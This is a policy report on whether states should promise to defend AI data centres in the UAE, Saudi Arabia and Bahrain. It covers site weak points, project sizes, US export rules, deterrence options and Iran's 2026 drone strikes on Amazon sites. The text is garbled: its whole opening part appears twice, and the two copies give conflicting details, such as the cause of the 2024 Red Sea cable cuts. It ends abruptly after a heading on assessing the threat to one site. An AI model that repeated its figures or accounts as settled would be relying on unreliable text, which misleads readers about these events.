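# Security commitments to protect AI infrastructure abroad: options, force requirements and escalation risks

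## AI data centres abroad and the promises a state can make about them

An AI data centre is a building or campus of specialised chips, with their power supply and cooling, where companies train AI models and run them for customers. American companies are putting some of these sites abroad, where electricity is cheap, permits come quickly and local investors share the cost. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offer all of this but lie within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Iran damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, soon after its war with the United States and Israel began. Khaama Press' *Iran Attack Sets Fire at Civilian Industrial Facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran was still firing on Bahrain in late November.

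A security commitment is a stated promise to help defend something abroad, whether by giving technical help or by fighting. States have made such commitments about territory and troops for centuries. A commitment to defend a data centre is more unusual, because the centre usually belongs to a company, stands on another state's land and serves customers in many countries.

### The parts of a site and what can stop it

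Engineers measure a data centre's size by the power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Electricity arrives from the grid at a substation, where transformers lower its voltage. Batteries and generators supply power if the grid fails. The chips turn nearly all of the electricity into heat. Pumps and chillers, often using a lot of water, must remove this heat as fast as the chips produce it, or the chips shut down. Fibre-optic cables connect the server halls to each other and to outside networks.

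Damage to a single supporting system can shut down an AI data centre, so an attacker doesn't need to reach the chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, lists cooling systems, transformers and generators as parts whose loss can take a large cluster of chips offline.

The chips in an AI data centre cost far more than the grid equipment that powers them, but the grid equipment is more exposed. In October 2026 Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled AI company, expanded its order from the American chip designer Nvidia to as much as 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). At the ratios in that order, a 200 MW site would hold between 60,000 and 85,000 chips. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to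 expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes two loans to Humain, one of up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million) for chips drawing some 25 MW and one of up to SR1.4 billion (about $370 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections meant to serve up to 1 GW. Per megawatt, the chip loan is roughly thirty times as large as the grid loan, though this ratio is only indicative because loan ceilings are not prices. Transformers usually stand outdoors, and the chips cannot run without them.

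A data centre's weak points also extend well beyond its fence. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the UAE government, told a conference in November that protection has to cover substations, cable routes, subsea links and every vendor with remote access to a site's systems (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). Damage to the cables is probably the easiest of these to withstand. When a ship's dragging anchor cut cables in the Red Sea in 2024, eleven of the fourteen there kept working, though repairs took months, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts four cut cables and puts the disruption at about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. By either count, the network kept running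 at a slower speed, whereas a data centre cannot keep running without cooling.

Cloud companies have long planned for the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network links. Zones are far enough apart that a fire or grid fault should not take out two at once, but close enough that data passes between them almost instantly. Customers who keep copies in two zones can keep operating if one is lost. Amazon's Saudi region, a $5.3 billion project due to open in December 2026 according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), will have three zones.

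This arrangement protects against accidents, which rarely hit two zones on the same day. But an enemy that knows where the zones are can attack several at once, and the March strikes damaged two of Amazon's zones in the UAE. EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its UAE zones.

Zones also suit ordinary cloud services better than AI training. A bank's website can restart on machines in another city. A training run is a single job spread over tens of thousands of chips, which operators pack together on one site because the chips constantly exchange results. The company can keep a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, but to continue training, it needs a second available cluster of similar size, and few companies have one.

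### How big the Gulf projects are, and how much of them exists

News reports often treat two Emirati projects as one. The larger is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at 5 GW. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The smaller is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that costs about $30 billion and is the campus's first phase. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the campus, and Stargate's American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. At full capacity, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

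Most of this is still a plan. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE as "almost finished" and cites an executive at a state AI company who said that work had never stopped. An industry study summarised in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* projects that this first phase will start running in the last quarter of 2026, with another 250 MW in each quarter after that if the programme stays on schedule. The location of any capacity beyond the first gigawatt is undecided, and Emirati planners will probably spread it over several sites, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

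According to the same industry study, the 124 working data centres in the six Gulf monarchies have a combined capacity of about 1,056 MW, of which the UAE accounts for 476 MW. Once complete, Stargate UAE alone would roughly match the region's current capacity.

Saudi Arabia's targets are just as large and its construction is further behind. Humain aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its flagship at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, is planned at 1.5 GW. According to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), builders have begun the first 100 MW, and the first outside tenant does not expect any capacity there before the end of 2027. The 2027 target looks very hard to meet, given that the Al Bayan study finds only about 1.2 GW under construction in the whole Gulf, although the property firm JLL counts 2.2 GW across the entire Middle East. A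 protection agreement signed today would mostly cover building sites for its first year or two.

The chips for all of this need American permission. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, rewrote its treatment of the UAE. The text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), does three main things:

- It takes the UAE off two restrictive country lists, for chemical and biological items and for missile technology, and puts it on the list with the widest licence exceptions.
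- It keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE in general, but waives it for Emirati government agencies, for G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and for eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries.
- It ends the waiver for G42 and Core42 on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it.

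Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's note, explains that the rule widens the UAE's access to licence exceptions, which carry conditions. Some press coverage wrongly described chips and military goods as simply licence-free for the UAE. Saudi Arabia has less favourable treatment. The political economist June Park, quoted by EnterpriseAM, says Riyadh holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE now has a standing status.

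BIS justifies the rule partly by military ties, citing the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and its role in the American campaign against Iran. The rule also lets the approved American companies bring in security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centres. It does not commit the United States to defend the sites where the chips end up.

### Host state, operator and protecting state

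Any commitment to protect a data centre abroad involves a host state where the facility stands, an operator (the company that runs it) and a protecting state that offers help with defence. For Amazon's site in Bahrain, the protecting state would be the United States, whose Fifth Fleet has its headquarters there, if it chose to make a promise.

The host, the operator and the protecting state have overlapping but different interests. The host wants foreign investors to keep believing the country is safe. The operator wants to restore service, and a global cloud company can often do so by moving its customers' work to another region and leaving the damaged site for later. The protecting state cares about the chips, the trained models and its own standing, and has to weigh these against the risk of war. The host and the operator can also be hard to separate. G42 is nominally a company, but Sheikh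 Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If G42 became a US company to keep its access to chips, the United States would have a new American operator in the UAE and perhaps a new argument for defending it.

A state may promise to protect a private building abroad because it wanted the building there. Soliman (2026) argues in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that Gulf money and energy help the American AI industry grow faster and keep the region on American technology, when China would gladly supply its own. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. If the Gulf sites cannot be defended, that bargain is worth much less to both sides.

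Another reason is that the protecting state may have helped make the site a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit Amazon's Bahrain site for supporting the US military. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military commitments, blames Washington for turning investment in these centres into a loyalty test and then putting them to military use. Readers who accept this argument could conclude either that the United States owes the hosts protection or that it should stop giving Iran a reason to attack.

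One argument against promising protection is that an attack would do little harm to the protecting state. According to EuroZprávy.cz, a CSIS analyst told CNN that strikes on Gulf data centres would mainly hurt the Gulf economies and their reputation as a safe place to invest, not the United States. The earlier CSIS analysis, from before the war, predicts that computing will tie Washington to the Gulf more closely than current doctrine allows for. I think both can be right, because the United States' stake depends on what the data centres are used for.

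## AI data centres abroad and the promises a state can make about them

An AI data centre is a building or campus of specialised chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies use these sites to train AI models and to run finished models for customers. American companies are putting some of them abroad, where electricity is cheap, permits come quickly and local investors cover part of the cost. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offer all of this but lie within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Iran damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, soon after its war with the United States and Israel began. It was still firing on Bahrain in late November, according to Khaama Press' *Iran Attack Sets Fire at Civilian Industrial Facility in Bahrain* (2026).

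A security commitment is any promise to help defend something abroad, whether by giving technical help or by fighting. States have long made such commitments about territory. A commitment to protect a data centre is stranger, because the centre usually belongs to a company, stands on another state's land and serves customers in many countries.

### The parts of a site and what can stop it

Engineers size a data centre by the electricity it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Electricity arrives from the grid at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Batteries and generators provide backup power if the grid fails. The chips turn nearly all of the electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and often a lot of water must remove as fast as the chips produce it, or the chips shut down. Fibre-optic cables connect the data halls to each other and to the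 outside world.

Damage to any one of these systems can stop the rest. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, lists cooling systems, transformers and generators as parts whose loss can take a large cluster of chips offline, so an attacker can disable the cluster without reaching the chips.

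An AI data centre's chips cost far more than the equipment that supplies their power, but that equipment is the weaker point. In October 2026 Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled AI company, expanded its order from the American chip designer Nvidia to as much as 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). By the ratios in that order, a 200 MW site would hold between 60,000 and 85,000 chips. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes two loans to Humain, one of up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million) for chips drawing some 25 MW, and one of up to SR1.4 billion (about $370 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections meant to serve up to 1 GW. Per megawatt, that is roughly thirty times as much for the chips as for the grid equipment, though the ratio is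 only indicative because loan ceilings are not prices. A transformer costs little compared with the chips it powers, but it usually stands outdoors, and the chips cannot run without it.

A data centre's weak points also extend well beyond its fence. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the UAE government, said in November that protection has to cover substations, cable routes, subsea links and every vendor with remote access to a site's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Of these, damage to cables is probably the easiest to withstand. When a ship hit by the Houthis sank in the Red Sea in 2024, its anchor cut three of the fourteen cables there. The other eleven kept working, though repairs took months, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*. *If Compute is the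 New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports four cut cables that year and estimates that about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East was disrupted. On either count, the network slowed but kept running, whereas a data centre cannot keep running without cooling.

Cloud companies have long planned for the loss of a building by dividing each of their regions into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network links. Zones are far enough apart that a fire or a grid fault should not disable two at once, and close enough that data passes between them almost instantly. A customer who keeps copies in two zones survives the loss of one. Amazon's $5.3 billion Saudi region, due to open in December 2026 according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), will have three zones.

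Spreading a cloud service across several zones protects it against accidents, which rarely hit two places on the same day. But an enemy that knows their locations can attack several zones at once, and the March strikes damaged two of Amazon's zones in the UAE. EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

Zones also suit ordinary cloud services better than AI training. A bank's website can restart on machines in another city. A training run is one job spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so operators put them together on one site. The company can keep a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, but it can continue training only if a second cluster of similar size is available.

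### How big the Gulf projects are, and how much of them exists

News reports often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi with Stargate UAE, its first phase. The campus has a planned capacity of 5 GW, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster that costs about $30 billion. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the work, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco among its American partners. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the campus at full size could draw as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

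Most of Stargate UAE is still a plan. Its first 200 MW is nearly finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, in which an executive at a state AI company says that work never stopped during the war. An industry study summarised in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* forecasts that this part will start running in the last quarter of 2026, with another 250 MW following each quarter if the programme stays on schedule. The location of capacity beyond the first gigawatt is undecided, but Emirati planners will probably spread it over several sites, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

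According to the study in Al Bayan, the 124 working data centres in the six Gulf monarchies have a combined capacity of about 1,056 MW, of which the UAE accounts for 476 MW. Once complete, Stargate UAE would roughly match the region's current total.

Saudi Arabia's targets are just as large. Humain aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. It plans a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, where builders have begun the first 100 MW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The first foreign tenant expects no capacity there before the last quarter of 2027. The 2027 target looks very hard to meet. Al Bayan reports only about 1.2 GW under construction in the whole Gulf. The property firm JLL, cited by EnterpriseAM, gives a higher figure of 2.2 GW, but for the entire Middle East. A protection agreement signed today would mostly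 cover building sites for its first year or two.

The chips for these data centres need American permission. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, eased its export rules for the UAE in a final rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS took the country off two restrictive lists, for chemical and biological items and for missile technology, and moved it to the group with the widest licence exceptions. Advanced AI chips going to the UAE still generally need a licence, but BIS waived that requirement for Emirati government agencies, for G42 and the related company Core42, and for eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The waiver for G42 and Core42 runs out on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the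 two have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it.

A US rule widens the UAE's access to export licence exceptions, but these carry conditions, according to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Some press coverage was less careful and described chips and military goods as licence-free for the UAE. Saudi Arabia has less favourable treatment. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Riyadh holds a licence which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE now has a standing status.

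BIS justifies the rule partly by military ties, citing the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and its part in the American campaign against Iran. The approved American companies may also bring in security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centres. The rule does not commit the United States to defend the places where the chips end up.

### Host state, operator and protecting state

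Any commitment to protect an AI data centre abroad involves three parties: the host state, where the facility stands; the operator, the company that runs it; and the protecting state, which offers help with defence. For Amazon's site in Bahrain, these are Bahrain, Amazon and, if it chose to make a promise, the United States, whose Fifth Fleet has its headquarters there.

The host, the operator and the protecting state have overlapping but different interests. The host wants foreign investors to keep believing the country is safe. The operator wants to restore its service, and a global cloud company can often move its customers' work to another region and repair the damaged site later. The protecting state cares about the chips, the trained models and its own standing, and must weigh these against the risk of war. The host and the operator can also be hard to separate. G42 is nominally a company,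 but the man who controls it, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If G42 became a US company to keep its chip access, Washington would have a new American operator on Emirati soil, and perhaps a new argument for defending it.

A state that promises to protect a private building abroad often does so because it wanted the building there. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, argues that Gulf money and appetite for large projects speed up the American AI industry from outside, and that American chips and standards keep the region from moving towards Chinese ones. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. If the Gulf sites cannot be defended, that bargain loses much of its value to both sides.

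The protecting state may also have helped make a data centre a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because it had supplied intelligence to the US military. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military commitments, blames Washington for making investment in these centres a loyalty test and then using them for military purposes. If that criticism is right, one could conclude that the United States owes the host countries protection, or that it should keep military work out of the centres.

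One argument against a promise is that an attack might do the protecting state little harm. A CSIS analyst, in comments to CNN reported by EuroZprávy.cz, expects strikes on Gulf data centres to hurt mainly the Gulf economies and their reputation as a safe place to invest. The earlier CSIS analysis, from before the war, predicts that computing will bind Washington to the Gulf more tightly than its doctrine states. Both can be right, because the harm to the United States depends on what the data centres run. Losing a regional cloud site would be a nuisance, but losing one of a few clusters able to train the most advanced models would be serious, and Brookings warns that a concentration of such clusters abroad could lead to more American security commitments. A promise also creates what economists call moral hazard, where a protected party takes more risk because someone else bears the losses.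 The promise makes an exposed site look safer, so companies build more there, which makes the promise harder to withdraw.

### Deterrence and escalation

Most commitments aim to prevent an attack, through deterrence by denial or deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes an attack too likely to fail to be worth launching. Emirati planners, for example, want interceptors and jamming equipment around their data centres. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, whether or not the attack succeeds. Iran uses it too. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, has threatened to strike Gulf data centres with American investment if the conflict with the United States flares up again, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.

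Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on another state. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, commits the United States to treat an attack on Estonia as an attack on itself. Such threats are harder to believe than threats in self-defence, because the state making them has to accept danger for someone else's sake. A threat to defend a company's data centre on foreign soil is even harder to believe.

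A conflict escalates vertically when it becomes more violent and horizontally when it spreads to new places, targets or parties. A protecting state would escalate vertically if it answered a drone strike on one substation by bombing the attacker's missile factories. Iran escalated horizontally in 2026 when it answered American and Israeli air strikes by firing on neighbours that host US forces.

### The ladder of options

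A protecting state can choose among six broad kinds of commitment. They are listed below from least to most political exposure, at least in theory.

| Option | Forces it needs | What it can and cannot stop | How it could widen a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and advice | Satellites, radars and analysts, mostly in service already | Gives warning and better site design; stops no weapon itself | The attacker may treat shared targeting data as taking part |
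| Cyber protection | Small expert teams, on site or remote | Finds intruders on networks; no use against drones | The teams may expose a rival's spying and provoke a reply |
| Sale of air defences | Production capacity, trainers, spare interceptors | Some missiles and drones, while the host's stock lasts | Resupply in wartime makes the seller a participant in the attacker's eyes |
| Own air-defence crews | Batteries, radars, guards, relief crews, interceptors | The same weapons, with experienced crews from the start | The crews become targets |
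| Pledge to consult | None in particular | Nothing directly; may make an attacker hesitate | Creates an expectation of more |
| Pledge to respond by force | Forces able to strike the attacker | May deter open attacks; weak against attacks nobody can trace | Commits the state to retaliate, which invites a further round |

A state can combine these, and usually would. Their order is misleading in one place, because a pledge to consult looks weightier than a deployment of crews. The pledge is a formal promise about war, but it obliges the parties only to talk, while a crew under fire leaves its government much less choice about how to respond. Strategists call a small force abroad a tripwire when its losses would be expected to draw its home state into the fighting, and an air-defence battery can become one without anybody intending it. On November 21 the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have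 destroyed two American Patriot radars in Bahrain. Khaama Press notes that nobody had independently verified this, but the claim shows which targets Iran wants credit for hitting.

A security commitment can draw the protecting state into a war it would otherwise have avoided, a danger called entrapment. The host and the operator face the opposite danger, that the protecting state will find a reason to stay out. Sales and advice leave it free to do that, whereas by pledging force it tries to give up that freedom in advance.

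A data centre's location can give it some military protection without any promise to its operator. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. Defences for the base may also cover part of the campus, and an attack aimed at one may hit the other.

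## Judging the threat: the attacks of 2026

A state weighing a promise to protect a data centre needs to estimate how likely an attack is and how long it would put the site out of use. Before March 2026 nobody had wartime evidence for either estimate. Iran's strikes on Amazon were the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to the Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one war and one attacker, and the only confirmed damage to data centres is at Amazon's.

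### The strikes of March and April

The United States and Israel launched a surprise offensive against Iran on February 28, according to Europa Press' *Irán advierte a los países de la región contra "dar recursos* (2026). Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, an Amazon data centre in the UAE caught fire. On its status page, Amazon attributed the fire to "objects that struck the data center", according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. Firefighters then shut off the building's power supply and its generators, so even undamaged machines stopped.

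According to The Stack, Amazon took nearly 36 hours from its first notice of trouble to name drones as the cause. In the meantime, it would not confirm to 404 Media that Iran was responsible. A protecting state that relied on the operator to report an attack would have lost that time, so it needs its own radar tracks or the host country's.

In its fuller account, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its buildings in the UAE and that another had landed near a building in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as reporting structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires. The Bahrain site lost power even though the drone landed outside it, so a threat estimate can count a near miss as a hit.

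The drones knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Customers lost rented servers, file storage and databases. Tom's Hardware lists the ride-hailing company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and three large Emirati banks among those reporting disruption. The evidence linking the banks' disruption to Amazon is limited. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption without mentioning Amazon, and Reuters cited one unnamed source for its report that the outage had affected banks.

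In late March Amazon announced in *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* that the war had disrupted its whole Bahrain region, and again asked customers to move their work elsewhere. On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies across the Gulf and set a deadline of 8 p.m. the next day. On April 1 Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's premises after an Iranian attack. According to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026), a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the attack had damaged Amazon's operations. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* places the strike at the Hamala headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company that houses Amazon equipment.

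Officials have confirmed the fire, but at first the only evidence linking it to Amazon was one anonymous source and the attacker's claim. Amazon has since confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April. That makes the link very plausible, although press accounts of Amazon's statement give only the month of the loss.

The claim about Oracle is much weaker, and the evidence supports no more than debris falling on an office building. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) quotes an April 2 statement in which the Guards said they had hit "data centres of two American companies Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain". Dubai's government media office called the Oracle report fake news (NDTV's *Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes*). A day later the same office admitted that debris from an interception had fallen on the facade of the Oracle building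 in Dubai Internet City, a business park, and said that nobody was hurt (w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*). Nobody independent has confirmed damage to an Oracle data centre. Both governments had reasons to mislead, since Iran wanted to look able to carry out its threat and Dubai wanted investors to stay calm.

EnterpriseAM's October review of the attacks lists no data centre hit after April. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June that largely ended the active fighting, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by the Iranian news site Tabnak. But EnterpriseAM describes bursts of missile and drone strikes since then, weaker than those of March and April. Iranian fire on Bahrain in late November fits EnterpriseAM's account better. The United States has blockaded Iran by sea for about five months, and talks to end the war have stalled, according to Știrile ProTV.

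### What Amazon could not restore

On April 30, Amazon said that its UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, though some work there still ran normally. It said repairs in both countries would take several months. Amazon had already waived all usage charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and it suspended billing during repairs, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*.

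By September 15 Amazon had given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, as well as the data lost in the UAE zone that caught fire first on March 1. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, one of which the March 1 drones had missed, and on the equipment that all three share. It promised updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027. The company said the Bahrain damage was more than its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand", in a statement that The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reprints from Reuters.

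Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, blames the failure of Amazon's backups on damage to several sites at once. That fits the UAE, where two zones failed on the same day, but in Bahrain the losses came weeks apart. Repairs there evidently took longer than Iran needed to strike again, so an attacker who can return every few weeks doesn't have to hit every site on the same night.

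Amazon began urging customers to leave its Bahrain region after the first zone was damaged in March, and most had moved their data out before the region failed in April. Customers who had neither moved nor kept a backup elsewhere lost their data permanently.

### Few sites hit, long outages

The market research firm Arizton, cited by Știrile ProTV, counted about 115 data centres in operation in the six Gulf monarchies. The figure in an industry study summarised by Al Bayan is similar, at 124. Iran damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and two in Bahrain, between 3 and 4 percent of the total.

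The share of sites hit was small, but the outages were long. On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, neither Amazon region had returned to normal, and Bahrain had no date for reopening. Multiplying that share by the length of the outages gives an average loss of about a week per Gulf site over that period. This average understates how serious the outages were, because nearly all sites lost no time to a direct attack, while customers of one company lost half a year or more.

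Repairs to an AI data centre could take longer still. EnterpriseAM's sources blame some construction delays in the Gulf on the worldwide rush to build data centres, which has strained equipment supply, and others on the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A damaged site would need transformers and chillers from the same suppliers, possibly by the same sea route. Keeping spares in the country would shorten the outage whether or not a protecting state acted.

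### Iran's stated reasons

Iran has given several reasons for hitting data centres, and they don't all point to the same targets.

The Guards cited military use as their reason for the Bahrain strike, and Amazon declined to comment on it. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs Zephr.xyz, said that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work, at what it calls Impact Levels 4 and 5, in the United States, but that contractors' data and "non-operational" data might have been affected. There is no public evidence that the strikes interrupted an American military operation.

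Iran has also presented the strikes as retaliation. Tehran said it attacked American business interests in the Gulf in response to American strikes on civilian sites in Iran, according to the Al Jazeera report in Tabnak. When the Guards claimed the April strikes, they said they were responding to the killing of Iranians and disabling a "terror machine".

Outside analysts put more weight on Iran's aim of exerting pressure. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios, in *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, that Iran hits civilian infrastructure to signal to its opponents that fighting it directly will hurt them. Andreas Krieg, who teaches security studies at King's College London, told Al Jazeera in October that Iran's newer threats were intended as deterrence and addressed to Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as much as to Washington. He thinks Iran hopes that Gulf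 governments will argue against another round of American strikes.

All these explanations assume that Iran meant to hit the data centres. RUSI, a London defence think tank, judges this highly likely for the UAE in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, because Iran had been hitting its Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is large enough for its drones to hit easily. This infers intent from accuracy, but two direct hits on one company's separate buildings on the same day are unlikely to be an accident.

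### Lists, deadlines and threats

The Guards published their first target list only after the March 1 strikes. On March 11 Tasnim, a news agency close to them, listed about 30 sites as enemy technology infrastructure, including assets of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The Tel Aviv examples that the Latvian outlet Press.lv cites are mostly offices and an engineering centre. A company on the list could therefore expect attacks on its workplaces as well as its servers.

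The March 31 warning was more specific, with the Guards naming 18 firms and telling employees and neighbours to evacuate. Al Bawaba describes all 18 as American, while Al Jazeera, relayed by UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*, counted 17 American companies and G42, which EnterpriseAM also places on the list. In the days after the deadline, Iran claimed to have hit Oracle and Amazon. Only the Amazon claim is credible, so most of the named firms were threatened but not hit.

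In April an Iranian video showed the Stargate UAE construction site with the on-screen text "Nothing stays hidden from our sight, though hidden by Google". The same month Tasnim published maps of the Gulf's internet cables and cloud sites. Gândul's *Iranul a luat în vizor cablurile submarine și infrastructura cloud din Golf* reports that some analysts took the maps as a warning. The maps and the video revealed little that was secret. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who before the war opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf, notes that these sites are already on Google Maps.

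The threats resumed in October, when the security council head Mohsen Rezaei told the Iranian channel Press TV that cables as well as data centres would be at risk if the United States resumed the war. He mentioned American-linked sites in the UAE and near the Strait of Hormuz, and valued American digital infrastructure in the region at more than $2 trillion, according to the Russian site iXBT. EnterpriseAM puts the major AI projects under construction across the Gulf at a little over $100 billion. Rezaei may be counting far more than AI, but his figure is about twenty times larger, which suggests that he chose it for effect.

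A few days later, on October 18, the parliament speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf wrote on X that "The Persian Gulf Data Authority is coming." He told governments, funds and firms in the region to give no "finance, equity, land and energy" to AI or data companies that aid invasions, or face "our enforcement". AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms* carried the English text. Ghalibaf also leads Iran's negotiating team, so he may have meant the post partly as a bargaining move. He gave no details of the authority, and there is no sign yet that it exists.

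Ghalibaf's threat was broader than the earlier ones. The March list covered technology companies, while his warning covers whoever lends them money, leases them land or sells them electricity. In the Gulf, those are mostly the host states. A host that asked for protection only for its data centres would leave out the power company and the sovereign fund that Ghalibaf has now threatened.

In November Mehr News Agency, which had also reported Ghalibaf's post in *Ghalibaf warns regional states against anti-Iran use of AI*, ran a longer Persian article that singled out Stargate UAE, its cost and its closeness to Al Dhafra Air Base. The article claimed that a data centre loses its civilian immunity if it serves an army as well as an economy. Whether that is legally correct depends on the facts of each site. At the end of the month, as Stephen reported in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom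 into an economic nightmare*, Rezaei told CNN that strikes on American-funded data centres would cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression, but the analysts CNN consulted did not expect such a crisis.

### Estimating the threat to one site

A planner can use this record to estimate the threat to a site by asking who can reach it, with what weapons, for what purpose and with how much warning.

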